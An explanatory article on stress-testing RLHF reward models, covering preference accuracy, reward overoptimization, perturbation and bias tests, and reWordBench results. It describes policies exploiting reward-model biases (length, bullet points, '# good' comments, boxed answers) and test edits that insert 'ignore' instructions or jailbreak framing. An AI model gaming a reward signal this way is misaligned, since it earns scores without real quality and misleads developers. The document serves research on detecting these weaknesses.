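# Perturbation and bias stress tests for reward models

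## Reward models, preference accuracy and overoptimization

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is. AI developers use it as a stand-in for human judgement when they train language models, because people cannot rate every response that a training run produces. A stress test for a reward model is a set of deliberately edited inputs. Researchers reword an answer, pad it, reformat it, add flattery or insert a factual error, and then check whether the score changes when it should and stays the same otherwise.

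Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Then the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. The developers want to increase the true reward, meaning that answers are correct or that people would judge them to be good, but the algorithm optimizes the reward model's score.

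### Three kinds of reward model

The most common kind is a classifier trained on preference pairs. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single score, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. For training data, annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the two scores to the annotator's choice. If $y_c$ is the preferred response and $y_r$ the rejected one, then

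$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference inside the last bracket is the reward margin. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that the annotator prefers $y_c$, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 3 means 95%. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$ over all pairs, which increases the margin wherever it is small or negative.

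Only differences between scores matter here. Adding 10 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. The labels also don't record why annotators preferred a response. If annotators tend to prefer longer responses, a model that scores length will fit the labels fairly well. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned in training to score responses highly when they contained an apology.

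A generative judge is a language model that gives its verdict in text. Developers prompt it with instructions, the user's question and one or more responses, and ask which response is better or how good each one is. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes a variant in which the model answers whether a response is good, and the probability it assigns to "Yes" is the reward. A judge can also write out its reasoning before its verdict.

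A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), the usual design takes the prompt and the solution up to step $t$ and returns a number between 0 and 1 for that step. Training needs a label for each step, typically correct, neutral or incorrect. To rank whole solutions, developers must combine the step scores. One bad step barely lowers the mean score of a long solution but can sharply lower the minimum. The advantage of scoring steps is a denser training signal. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a single score at the end gives little information about which part of the response earned it.

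### Preference accuracy

The standard way to evaluate any of these models is to take pairs with a known better response and count how often the model scores that response higher. This share is the preference accuracy. An invented example with four pairs:

| Pair | Score of preferred response | Score of rejected response | Reward margin | Ranked correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 0.4 | +1.7 | yes |
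| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 | yes |
| C | −0.3 | −2.5 | +2.2 | yes |
| D | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.6 | no |

The reward model ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 75%. Pair B counts as much as pair C, although a shift of 0.2 in either of pair B's scores would reverse the order of its two responses.

Until 2024, developers mostly measured reward model accuracy on held-out portions of their own preference data, where annotators disagree so often that scores top out at 60 to 70%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, built the first general benchmark to replace these tests. They assembled almost 3,000 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, in four sections: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. They also included older preference sets as a fifth section, at half weight. They looked for pairs with a checkable reason for the preference.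 For instance, they paired working code with the same code containing a bug, and in the hard chat section they paired a good answer with a polished answer to a slightly different question.

Guessing scores 50% on RewardBench. The best of the more than 80 models that Lambert and colleagues tested scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on ordinary chat but only 76.8 on hard chat. The runner-up scored 85.7 overall but only 65.8 on hard chat. In most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The leading models from the first benchmark scored 20 or more points lower on this one. A classifier came first with 84.1 and a judge-type model second with 82.1, so the choice between those two designs makes little difference to accuracy.

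### Two ways to optimize a policy

In use, a reward model guides a search over any text the policy can write, rather than only ranking pairs that someone else has chosen.

The milder form of search is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the top scorer. The policy's weights stay as they were. Researchers measure how far this moves the output from the starting policy $\pi_0$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

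$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is zero when both policies give every response the same probability and grows as the new policy favours responses that the old one seldom wrote. For best-of-N the conventional value is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. That comes to 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at N = 16 and still only 5.9 at N = 1,000.

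Policy-gradient training changes the policy's weights. The policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the update makes responses that scored above expectation more likely and the others less likely. The difference between the actual and expected score is called the advantage, and the common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra network to predict the expected reward at each token (a word or word fragment). PPO also clips its updates, which means it stops adjusting a token's probability once that probability has changed by more than a set ratio in the intended direction.

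The other two algorithms don't use the extra network and compare several responses to the same prompt. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average of the other three scores, 2, from the last score, which gives the last response an advantage of 4. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average of all four scores and divides by their standard deviation, which gives the same response an advantage of about 1.6. Because of that division, scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 produce the same GRPO advantages. If four responses are equally good and the reward model scores them differently only because of a slight bias toward bullet points, GRPO trains on that bias as strongly as if the score differences were large.

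Most RLHF training also includes a KL penalty. The quantity to maximize becomes

$$r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point. (PPO and RLOO usually subtract the penalty from the reward; GRPO puts it in the loss.) The reason lies in what the reward model has seen. It learned from a finite set of responses, and as training carries the policy away from them, Pan and colleagues note, the reward model has to extrapolate. Lambert reports that the penalty has become less common as developers have moved towards rewards that a program can check, such as the answer to a maths problem, and that many reasoning set-ups switch it off. With a learned reward model the case for it remains.

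### The gold-and-proxy experiment

By 2022 researchers had often seen policies get worse while their reward scores rose, but few had measured the effect carefully because each measurement needs many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score was treated as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized policies against each proxy, using best-of-N and PPO, and tracked how the gold score changed.

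The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first, flattened and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the measure of distance, two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method (this $\beta$ is not the penalty weight). The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$, the true reward peaks at 0.8 when the KL distance is 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. At 9 nats, or about 22,000 samples, it has dropped to 0.6, even though extra samples can only raise the proxy score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then checked it at N = 60,000, so its fit there was a prediction.

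They offered two explanations for the shape. The first is that part of a proxy's score is noise, so selecting for a high score partly selects for noise that happened to raise it. Under simple assumptions about the noise, this makes the true reward grow more slowly than the proxy score but never makes it fall. They attributed the fall to responses outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns that longer is better, and optimization then pushes the policy to lengths where longer answers are no longer better. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which they interpreted as greater robustness.

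PPO used far more KL distance than best-of-N for the same gain, so KL distance is a poor measure for comparing methods. The KL penalty did not improve the true reward at any given distance. The penalty acted like early stopping, although the researchers warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

A gold model only stands in for human judges, and its errors may resemble those of the proxies trained on its labels. Still, the basic pattern has also appeared with other models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced it with openly available models and also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With those noisy labels and a single reward model, a KL penalty strong enough to prevent the decline reduced performance considerably. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting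 Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters to test how much more preference data helps. The peak true reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only about 40% when $M$ goes from 600 to 300,000. A plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well in several of their settings. Under either formula, more data makes the peak later and higher, but each further gain takes much more data than the last.

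### Overoptimization and exploitability

Overoptimization occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score while the true reward stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy still gets high scores from the reward model on new prompts, but those scores no longer track the true reward.

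Exploitability turns this into an attribute on which one can compare reward models: how much true reward is lost, or not gained, when a policy is optimized against a given one. In a gold-and-proxy experiment it has a natural formula. Let $\hat\pi_K$ be the policy optimized against the proxy within a KL budget $K$, and $\pi^*_K$ the policy optimized against the gold model within the same budget. Then

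$$\text{exploitability}(K) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_K}[r_{\text{gold}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi_K}[r_{\text{gold}}].$$

When the true reward is human judgement, training $\pi^*_K$ is impractical, so researchers use rougher measures. These include the drop in true reward from its peak and the gap between proxy score and true reward, which Gao and colleagues took as a sign of how far a policy had exploited the proxy. All of these measures depend on the policy, the algorithm and the budget as well as on the reward model. Malik and colleagues warn that the reward model with the highest benchmark score may not produce the best trained policy.

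A reward model can have high preference accuracy and still be exploitable. For example, a model might judge content well but add a small bonus for length. On a test set where the two responses in each pair are about equally long, the bonus almost never changes the order, and accuracy might be 90%. But if the same model is used for best-of-1,000 sampling and the responses are similar in quality, the bonus determines which one is selected, and the winner is one of the longest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model has to be reliable on the kinds of output that optimization will favour, as well as on those that annotators have already labelled.

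On the other side, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for their hypothesis that two proxies with equal error on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and training data. But their proxies shared the same architecture and source of labels, and developers choosing a reward model compare candidates that differ in both.

Padding a response with empty sentences and checking whether its score rises would expose the fault in the model with the length bonus. This test takes much less compute than a training run and needs no trained policy, but someone has to think of testing length first. Can a collection of such edits predict which reward models will fail under optimization, and do so better than preference accuracy?

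## How a stress test is built and scored

The design of these tests comes from software engineering, where testers often change a program's input and check its output without looking at the code. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to language software. When they swapped place names in tweets sent to airlines, which should not affect sentiment, Google's commercial sentiment model changed its prediction on 20.8% of the tweets. When they added insults such as "You are lame" to the end of tweets, the model's rating became noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. Neither test required labeled tweets, because the researchers compared each prediction with the model's prediction before the edit.

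Stress testing a reward model takes five steps. Researchers pick pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, usually from an existing benchmark such as RewardBench. They edit the text, using either a fixed rule or a language model. They check that each edit did what they intended and discard any that didn't. Then they run the reward model on the original and edited versions and compare the two sets of scores.

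### Invariance tests and sensitivity tests

An invariance test uses an edit that doesn't change a response's quality, or which of two responses is better, so the judgement should stay the same. A sensitivity test uses an edit that makes a response worse, so its score should fall.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) applies both harmless and harmful edits to process reward models' inputs. It measures the change in reward, $\Delta R = R(\tilde\tau) - R(\tau)$, between a piece of reasoning $\tau$ and its edited version $\tilde\tau$. Rewording or padding the reasoning should give a $\Delta R$ near zero. Inserting a false assumption, or pairing the reasoning with an unrelated question, should make $\Delta R$ clearly negative. Under the harmless edits, $\Delta R$ clustered tightly around zero for both models tested.

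Passing only invariance tests or only sensitivity tests doesn't show that a reward model is good. A model that gives every response a score of 0 has a $\Delta R$ of zero under any edit, so it passes every invariance test and fails every sensitivity test. A model that lowers the score after any change of wording does the opposite. Real models fall between these extremes. For instance, a model that mostly scores whether a response is on topic will give a paraphrase and a copy with the wrong date nearly the same score as the original, but only the paraphrase should keep its score.

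Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, built a sensitivity test by searching existing datasets for pairs of prompts that look alike but need different answers, such as questions about the primary colours in subtractive and additive colour models. Given the subtractive prompt, the reward model should score the correct answer (cyan, magenta and yellow) above the answer to the additive prompt (red, green and blue). Reward models with 7 billion parameters ranked the answers correctly 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 82.8% for people.

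Shen and colleagues also kept the answer fixed and swapped the prompts. The models were right 49.4% of the time and people 81.7%. This gap is less worrying than the first because the Bradley-Terry loss, RLOO and GRPO all depend only on score differences within a prompt, so a model that scores every response to one prompt too high by the same amount does no harm. The same reasoning doesn't excuse the 53.6%, because reward models are trained to rank answers to the same prompt.

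### Editing the prompt, both responses or one response

Researchers can add typos or an irrelevant web link to the prompt and leave both responses unchanged. This tests whether noise in the prompt alone affects how the reward model compares the responses. The relevant measure is the reward margin, the difference between the two scores, because both scores may shift by the same amount, which is harmless.

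Editing both responses in the same way tests whether a reward model's ranking of them stays the same when only their surface form changes. In *reWordBench*, a set of edited RewardBench pairs, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) put ten quotation marks before and after the prompt and each response. Even if the quotation marks are bad style and deserve a lower score, they affect both responses equally, so the better response should still score higher. Wu and colleagues therefore mainly test whether the ranking stays the same and don't require each score to stay the same.

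Editing only one response in a pair measures how much a feature changes the reward model's score. Suppose a model adds 0.3 points to any response with a bulleted list. If researchers add a list to both responses, the margin stays the same and the model passes. If they add a list only to the rejected response, the margin shrinks by 0.3, and any pair whose original margin was smaller than 0.3 changes order. A policy could exploit this bonus, like the length bonus described earlier, even though the model passes every test that edits both responses.

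One-response edits can also run in both directions. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a feature that might explain why one response scored higher than another by adding it to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the feature matters, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. When GPT-4o proposed the features, adding them worked 46 to 50% of the time, depending on the reward model, but both edits worked only 35 to 38% of the time. So about a quarter of the features that passed the first check failed the second. An addition can raise the score for other reasons, for example because the rewriter improved the response while adding the feature.

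### Did the edit change only what it should?

The main threat to the validity of these tests is that an edit may change more than the researcher intended. A fixed rule, such as putting spaces around punctuation, changes exactly what the researcher specifies, but it can only make simple edits. To make a response more technical or more flattering, researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite it, and language models tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite. If a flattering rewrite gets a different score, the cause could be the flattery or the tidying.

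A common safeguard is to compare the two texts with a model that measures similarity of meaning. Wu and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.7 for some of their edits. But texts with a high similarity can still differ in meaning. Shen and colleagues kept pairs of prompts with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.9 because those prompts looked alike but meant different things. The two teams used different similarity models, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but a threshold like this can easily let through an edit that swaps one important word.

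In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) told their rewriters to make minimal edits. They used three rewriters from different companies because a bias that appears with all three is less likely to come from one rewriter's habits. Another language model then checked whether each feature was present after the edit. For 16 of the 17 features, it was present in more than 90% of rewrites. For the other, long bullet points in place of short ones, it was present in only 77%. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee that nothing else changed. The checker was also a language model, which may overlook the same side effects that the rewriters introduce.

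### Rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) accept that rewrites have side effects and try to cancel them out. Their clearest demonstration uses a feature that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of" and scored −7.6. When asked to make it start with a consonant, GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see" but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

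They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the first rewrite so that it started with a vowel again. The result began "It was great to see", had no typos and scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is correct.

In general, let $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ be a rewrite of response $y$ that has the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ one that lacks it. If the original response has the feature, RATE computes

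$$\delta = r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

and if the original lacks it,

$$\delta = r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big).$$

The estimated effect of the feature on the reward is the average of $\delta$ over many responses. As Reber and colleagues planted more typos, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to it. With real reward models, comparing existing long responses with short ones gave a much larger estimate of the effect of length than RATE did.

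Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it adds the feature as when it removes it. The second is that a side effect adds the same amount to the reward whether or not the feature is present. The first assumption probably doesn't hold well for length. A rewriter tends to add facts and examples when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one, so these changes don't cancel.

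RATE also needs a feature that makes sense for the text. When Reber and colleagues asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, two rewrites turned it into one about making them "annoyingly the same size". Nobody has an objective measure of rewrite quality, so researchers still have to read samples. Because the side effects cancel only on average, the $\delta$ for a single response can be misleading.

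### Why a human baseline is needed

Even a perfect estimate of a feature's effect does not show whether the effect is a fault. For example, a reward model that gives higher scores to answers with numbered steps may have a formatting bias, or it may have correctly learned that people find numbered steps easier to follow.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's. They used RATE's double rewrites to make pairs in which one response had an exaggerated feature, such as list formatting, jargon or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote set the human preference. Their skew rate is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the exaggerated response. Their miscalibration rate is the share in which the model's choice differs from that of the human majority.

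The reward models preferred the list-formatted response in 89.5% of pairs, but they disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs because people mostly preferred the lists too. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Comparing skew rates alone can miss this kind of disagreement. If a model and a group of people each prefer the longer response in half the pairs, their skew rates match, but they could still disagree on every pair.

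Human votes are expensive, so Wang and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge. They counted a feature as a bias only if it raised the average reward and the judge preferred the response without it. For example, triple spaces between words raised a leading reward model's score by 0.41 on average in one batch of prompts, but the judge preferred the triple-spaced version in only 3% of pairs. A judge model works well for a fault this obvious, but for subtler features it could share the reward model's bias, and the test would miss it. Human votes have a similar weakness if the true reward is correctness, since people can also prefer a confident wrong answer.

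### The scores

Suppose a test has $N$ pairs. Let $m_i$ be the reward margin of pair $i$ before the edit, $m_i'$ the margin after it, and $d_i = m_i - m_i'$ the drop.

The accuracy drop is preference accuracy before the edit minus accuracy after it. It is easy to understand, but changes in opposite directions cancel out. If an edit turns ten correct rankings into wrong ones and ten wrong rankings into correct ones, the accuracy drop is zero. The flip rate, the share of pairs whose order changes in either direction, counts all twenty and can be computed without labels.

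Both measures ignore any change that stops short of reversing a pair. The mean score shift picks these up. When only one response is edited, it is the average change in that response's score:

$$\text{mean score shift} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[r(x_i,y_i') - r(x_i,y_i)\big].$$

When the edit affects the prompt or both responses, the corresponding measure is the mean drop in margin, $\bar d$. Both measures are in the reward model's own units. A model whose scores run from −20 to 20 will tend to show larger shifts than one whose scores run from 0 to 1, so the raw numbers can't be used to rank different models.

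The paired effect size solves this by dividing the mean drop by the standard deviation of the drops, $\bar d / s_d$. It measures how consistent the drops are, not how large they are. If every margin in a large test fell by between 0.009 and 0.011, the effect size would be about 10 or more, even though almost no rankings would change. The effect size is therefore best read with the flip rate or the accuracy drop.

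Here is an invented example with five pairs:

| Pair | Margin before | Margin after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| E | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

Accuracy falls by 20 percentage points, from 4/5 to 3/5. Only pair C changes order, so the flip rate is also 20%. The mean drop is 0.32 and the standard deviation of the drops is about the same, so the effect size is about 1.0, which is large by the usual conventions.

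### Could it be chance?

A sign-flip permutation test checks whether drops like these could easily arise by chance. If the edit makes no systematic difference, the "before" and "after" labels are interchangeable, so each drop was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The test keeps the sizes of the drops (0.5, 0.4, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1), tries every combination of plus and minus signs, and counts how many give a mean at least as large as the observed mean.

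The signs of five drops can be combined in $2^5 = 32$ ways. The real drops add up to 1.6. The total is 1.8 if all the signs are positive and 1.6 if one of the two 0.1s is negative. Every other combination gives less. So 3 of the 32 combinations give a total at least as large as the real one, and the one-sided p-value is 3/32, or about 0.09. That is above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the result is inconclusive despite the large effect size. If there were ten pairs, with each of the five drops appearing twice, the p-value would be 11/1,024, or about 0.01.

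Real tests have hundreds of pairs and far too many combinations to list, so researchers draw $B$ random combinations, count the number $c$ that do at least as well as the real data, and report $(c+1)/(B+1)$. The added 1s keep the p-value above zero. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this version but first converts each margin into a preference probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$. The conversion gives more weight to changes in close pairs. In the example, pair A's drop of 0.5 becomes a drop of 0.06 in probability, while pair C's drop of 0.7 becomes 0.17. The effect size falls to about 0.87 and the p-value stays at 3/32.

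Another problem is that stress tests usually come in large batches, so some are likely to give false positives. Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models with ten edits each, for a total of 260 tests. Even if no edit had any real effect, a significance cut-off of 0.05 would produce about 13 false positives.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Wang and colleagues use it when they screen features, but note that it may be too strict. With 260 tests, a result would need an uncorrected p-value below 0.0002. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. It sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/L$, and reports the first $k$. For example, if ten tests give p-values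 of 0.001, 0.008 and 0.012, with the rest above 0.05, Bonferroni keeps only the first and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps all three. Zang and colleagues use a variant that adjusts the threshold for each test, partly because they expect real effects to be more common for some groups of edits than for others.

Neither correction helps if researchers try many edits, keep the ones that move the score most and then report results from the same data. Wang and colleagues searched through hundreds of candidate features per topic, so they tested the features that passed screening on prompts the search had not used. Of these 17 features, only 10 showed a statistically significant effect for both the reward model and the judge.

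## Meaning-preserving rewrites

For *reWordBench*, Wu and colleagues edited the labelled pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways and measured how often reward models still scored the better response higher.

### The 28 edits

One RewardBench prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The preferred response is "Dolphin and shark." The rejected response names three animals instead of two (sharks, whales and dolphins).

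Nine of the edits use fixed templates. Some add clutter, such as quotation marks, spaces around punctuation, a random web link or the words "and true is true". Two copy the preferred response into the prompt, above or below the question, with an instruction to ignore it. Two others encode the prompt in a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet, by 13 places in Rot-13 and 2 in Rot-2.

Ten edits imitate noise that a reward model might encounter in use. In one, the language model Llama-3-70B paraphrases the prompt and both responses, so the example prompt becomes "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea." Others translate the text into Spanish and back five times, or convert it to speech and back. The rest add typos, delete a word or replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets.

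The last nine edits each apply to only one subject. The Python edits shorten the variable names, add a comment such as "# bad" after every line, or paste the other response's code after the final return statement, where it never runs. The maths edit swaps the formats of the two final answers. In safety, where the better response is a refusal, four edits wrap the harmful request in a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to comply.

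### Are the edits neutral?

Few of these edits preserve quality exactly, but Wu and colleagues compare rankings, so an edit only has to affect both responses equally.

Some edits may not meet even that condition. In the ocean example, the conversion to speech and back turned the correct answer into "Dolphin in Shark" but only added a misspelling to the rejected one. Deleting one word can reverse a sentence's meaning if that word is "not". A paraphrase may also repair a flawed response, which narrows the real gap in quality. Wu and colleagues read samples and found them reasonable, but do not claim strict equivalence.

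Other edits deliberately treat the two responses differently. One version of the comment edit puts "# bad" after each line of the correct code and "# good" after each line of the faulty code. The code runs as before, so the ranking should hold, but this edit is an attack rather than a rewording. The ciphers also test whether a model can decode text. The Rot-2 prompt printed in the paper describes a shift of 13 places, although the text uses a shift of 2.

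### How much accuracy fell

Wu and colleagues tested seven classifiers (3 to 27 billion parameters) and three generative judges (8 or 70 billion). All ten came from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for ten of the edits. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Edit | Median drop | Range over the ten models |
|---|---|---|
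| Quotation marks | 0 | −4 to 2 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 7 | −5 to 17 |
| Paraphrase | 12 | 8 to 16 |
| Look-alike letters | 32 | 20 to 39 |
| Preferred response above the prompt, "ignore" | 13 | 3 to 43 |
| Prompt in Rot-13 | 20 | 5 to 64 |
| "# bad" in both programs | 3 | −22 to 20 |
| "# bad" in correct code, "# good" in faulty code | 60 | 35 to 86 |
| Maths answer formats swapped | 10 | −1 to 23 |
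| Jailbreak framed as a story | 8 | −8 to 82 |

Adding quotation marks, extra spaces or web links lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points for any model, while paraphrasing lowered it by at least 7.9 points for every model. Eight of the ten models lost more accuracy to a clean paraphrase than to any of the five kinds of typo, even though the letter-swapping edit garbles half of the words. The models may rely on particular phrasings, which typos mostly preserve and paraphrases remove. The paraphraser may also have fixed flaws in some of the rejected responses, in which case part of the drop doesn't reflect a weakness in the reward models. The accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

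The comment edits are easier to interpret. When both programs carry the comment "# bad", most models rank them about as well as before. When the comments differ, nine of the ten models perform near or below chance. These models evidently treat the word "good" in a comment as a sign of good code, and a policy could learn to write such comments.

Neither a model's size nor its type made it robust to the edits. Under the jailbreak framed as a story, the accuracy of one 70-billion-parameter judge fell from 91% to 8%, while that of an 8-billion-parameter judge rose from 91% to 96%. The classifier that was most accurate on the unedited pairs lost the top rank under 18 of the 28 edits, so a developer who picks the top model on RewardBench may not get the best one for slightly different text.

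One classifier scored only 71% on the unedited pairs, which is odd for a leaderboard model, and many edits raised its accuracy. Its small drops in accuracy are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

Even when rankings held, the scores often changed a lot. Wu and colleagues suggest that this could destabilize reinforcement learning, and they regard the accuracy drops as a lower bound on the problem. With RLOO and GRPO, though, only shifts that differ between responses to the same prompt would do harm.

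### The boxed answers

The maths edit exposed a fault in RewardBench. In every maths pair, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box (a LaTeX formatting command), and the incorrect solution puts its answer under a heading. A model that checked only for the box would score 100%. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also gives this difference as a reason why results on these pairs may be unreliable.

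Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. The accuracy of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter classifier fell from 95.3% to 72.7%. Correct solutions scored lower and incorrect ones scored higher, as one would expect if the model rewarded the box itself.

Neither figure is a fair measure of how well the model judges maths, because the box helps it in the original pairs and misleads it in the swapped ones. Suppose that format alone decides a share $f$ of the pairs and that the model ranks a further share $c$ correctly on content. Then

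$$f + c = 95.3\%, \qquad c = 72.7\%,$$

which gives $f = 22.6\%$. If both solutions used the same format, the model would have to guess on that share and would get about half of it right, for an accuracy of roughly 84%. So under this simple model, the original benchmark overstates the classifier's accuracy by about 11 points, and the swapped version understates it by as much.

Wu and colleagues conclude that reward models overfit to these answer formats. But accuracy also fell from 79% to 59% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that they prompted to act as a judge and that OpenAI did not build to do well on RewardBench. Many models may have learned from their training data in general that boxed answers tend to come with good solutions. In either case, the format can inflate accuracy before an edit, and part of a large drop may be the loss of an advantage that the model should never have had.

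### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then tried to repair the problem in training. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses from open-ended conversations, so their reward model learns to predict a rating $s$ directly and not from pairs. For each response $y$, Llama-3-70B wrote a paraphrase $\tilde y$, and training minimized

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big].$$

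The first term penalizes errors in the predicted rating. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$ (normally 10), penalizes any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase.

For example, if a response has a rating of 4 and the model scores it at 3.5 and its paraphrase at 3.0, the loss is $0.25 + 10 \times 0.25 = 2.75$. If the model scored both versions at 3.25, the loss would be 0.56, even though the original's score would be further from its rating. The penalty therefore trades some accuracy for consistency.

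The results show the same trade-off. The table gives the accuracy of a standard model and the repaired one on the four sections of RewardBench, before and after editing.

| Section | Standard: unedited | Standard: edited | Standard: drop | Repaired: unedited | Repaired: edited | Repaired: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 | 66.4 | 57.7 | 8.7 |
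| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 | 78.9 | 73.1 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 20.7 | 84.9 | 69.1 | 15.8 |

On Chat Hard, the drop in accuracy shrank by nearly half, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on unedited pairs, which fell by 4.2 points, while accuracy on edited pairs rose by 3.6. On Safety, the repaired model was less accurate on both kinds of pair but still had the smaller drop. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of safety examples in the training data. Accuracy on edited pairs is a better guide than the size of the drop, and it improved in three of the four sections.

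For some edits, the gain was much larger. When the preferred response appeared above the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, a model trained without the penalty scored 28.2%. Accuracy rose to 65.8% with $\alpha = 10$ and to 72.0% with $\alpha = 20$, though with $\alpha = 20$ accuracy on unedited pairs fell by about 5 points.

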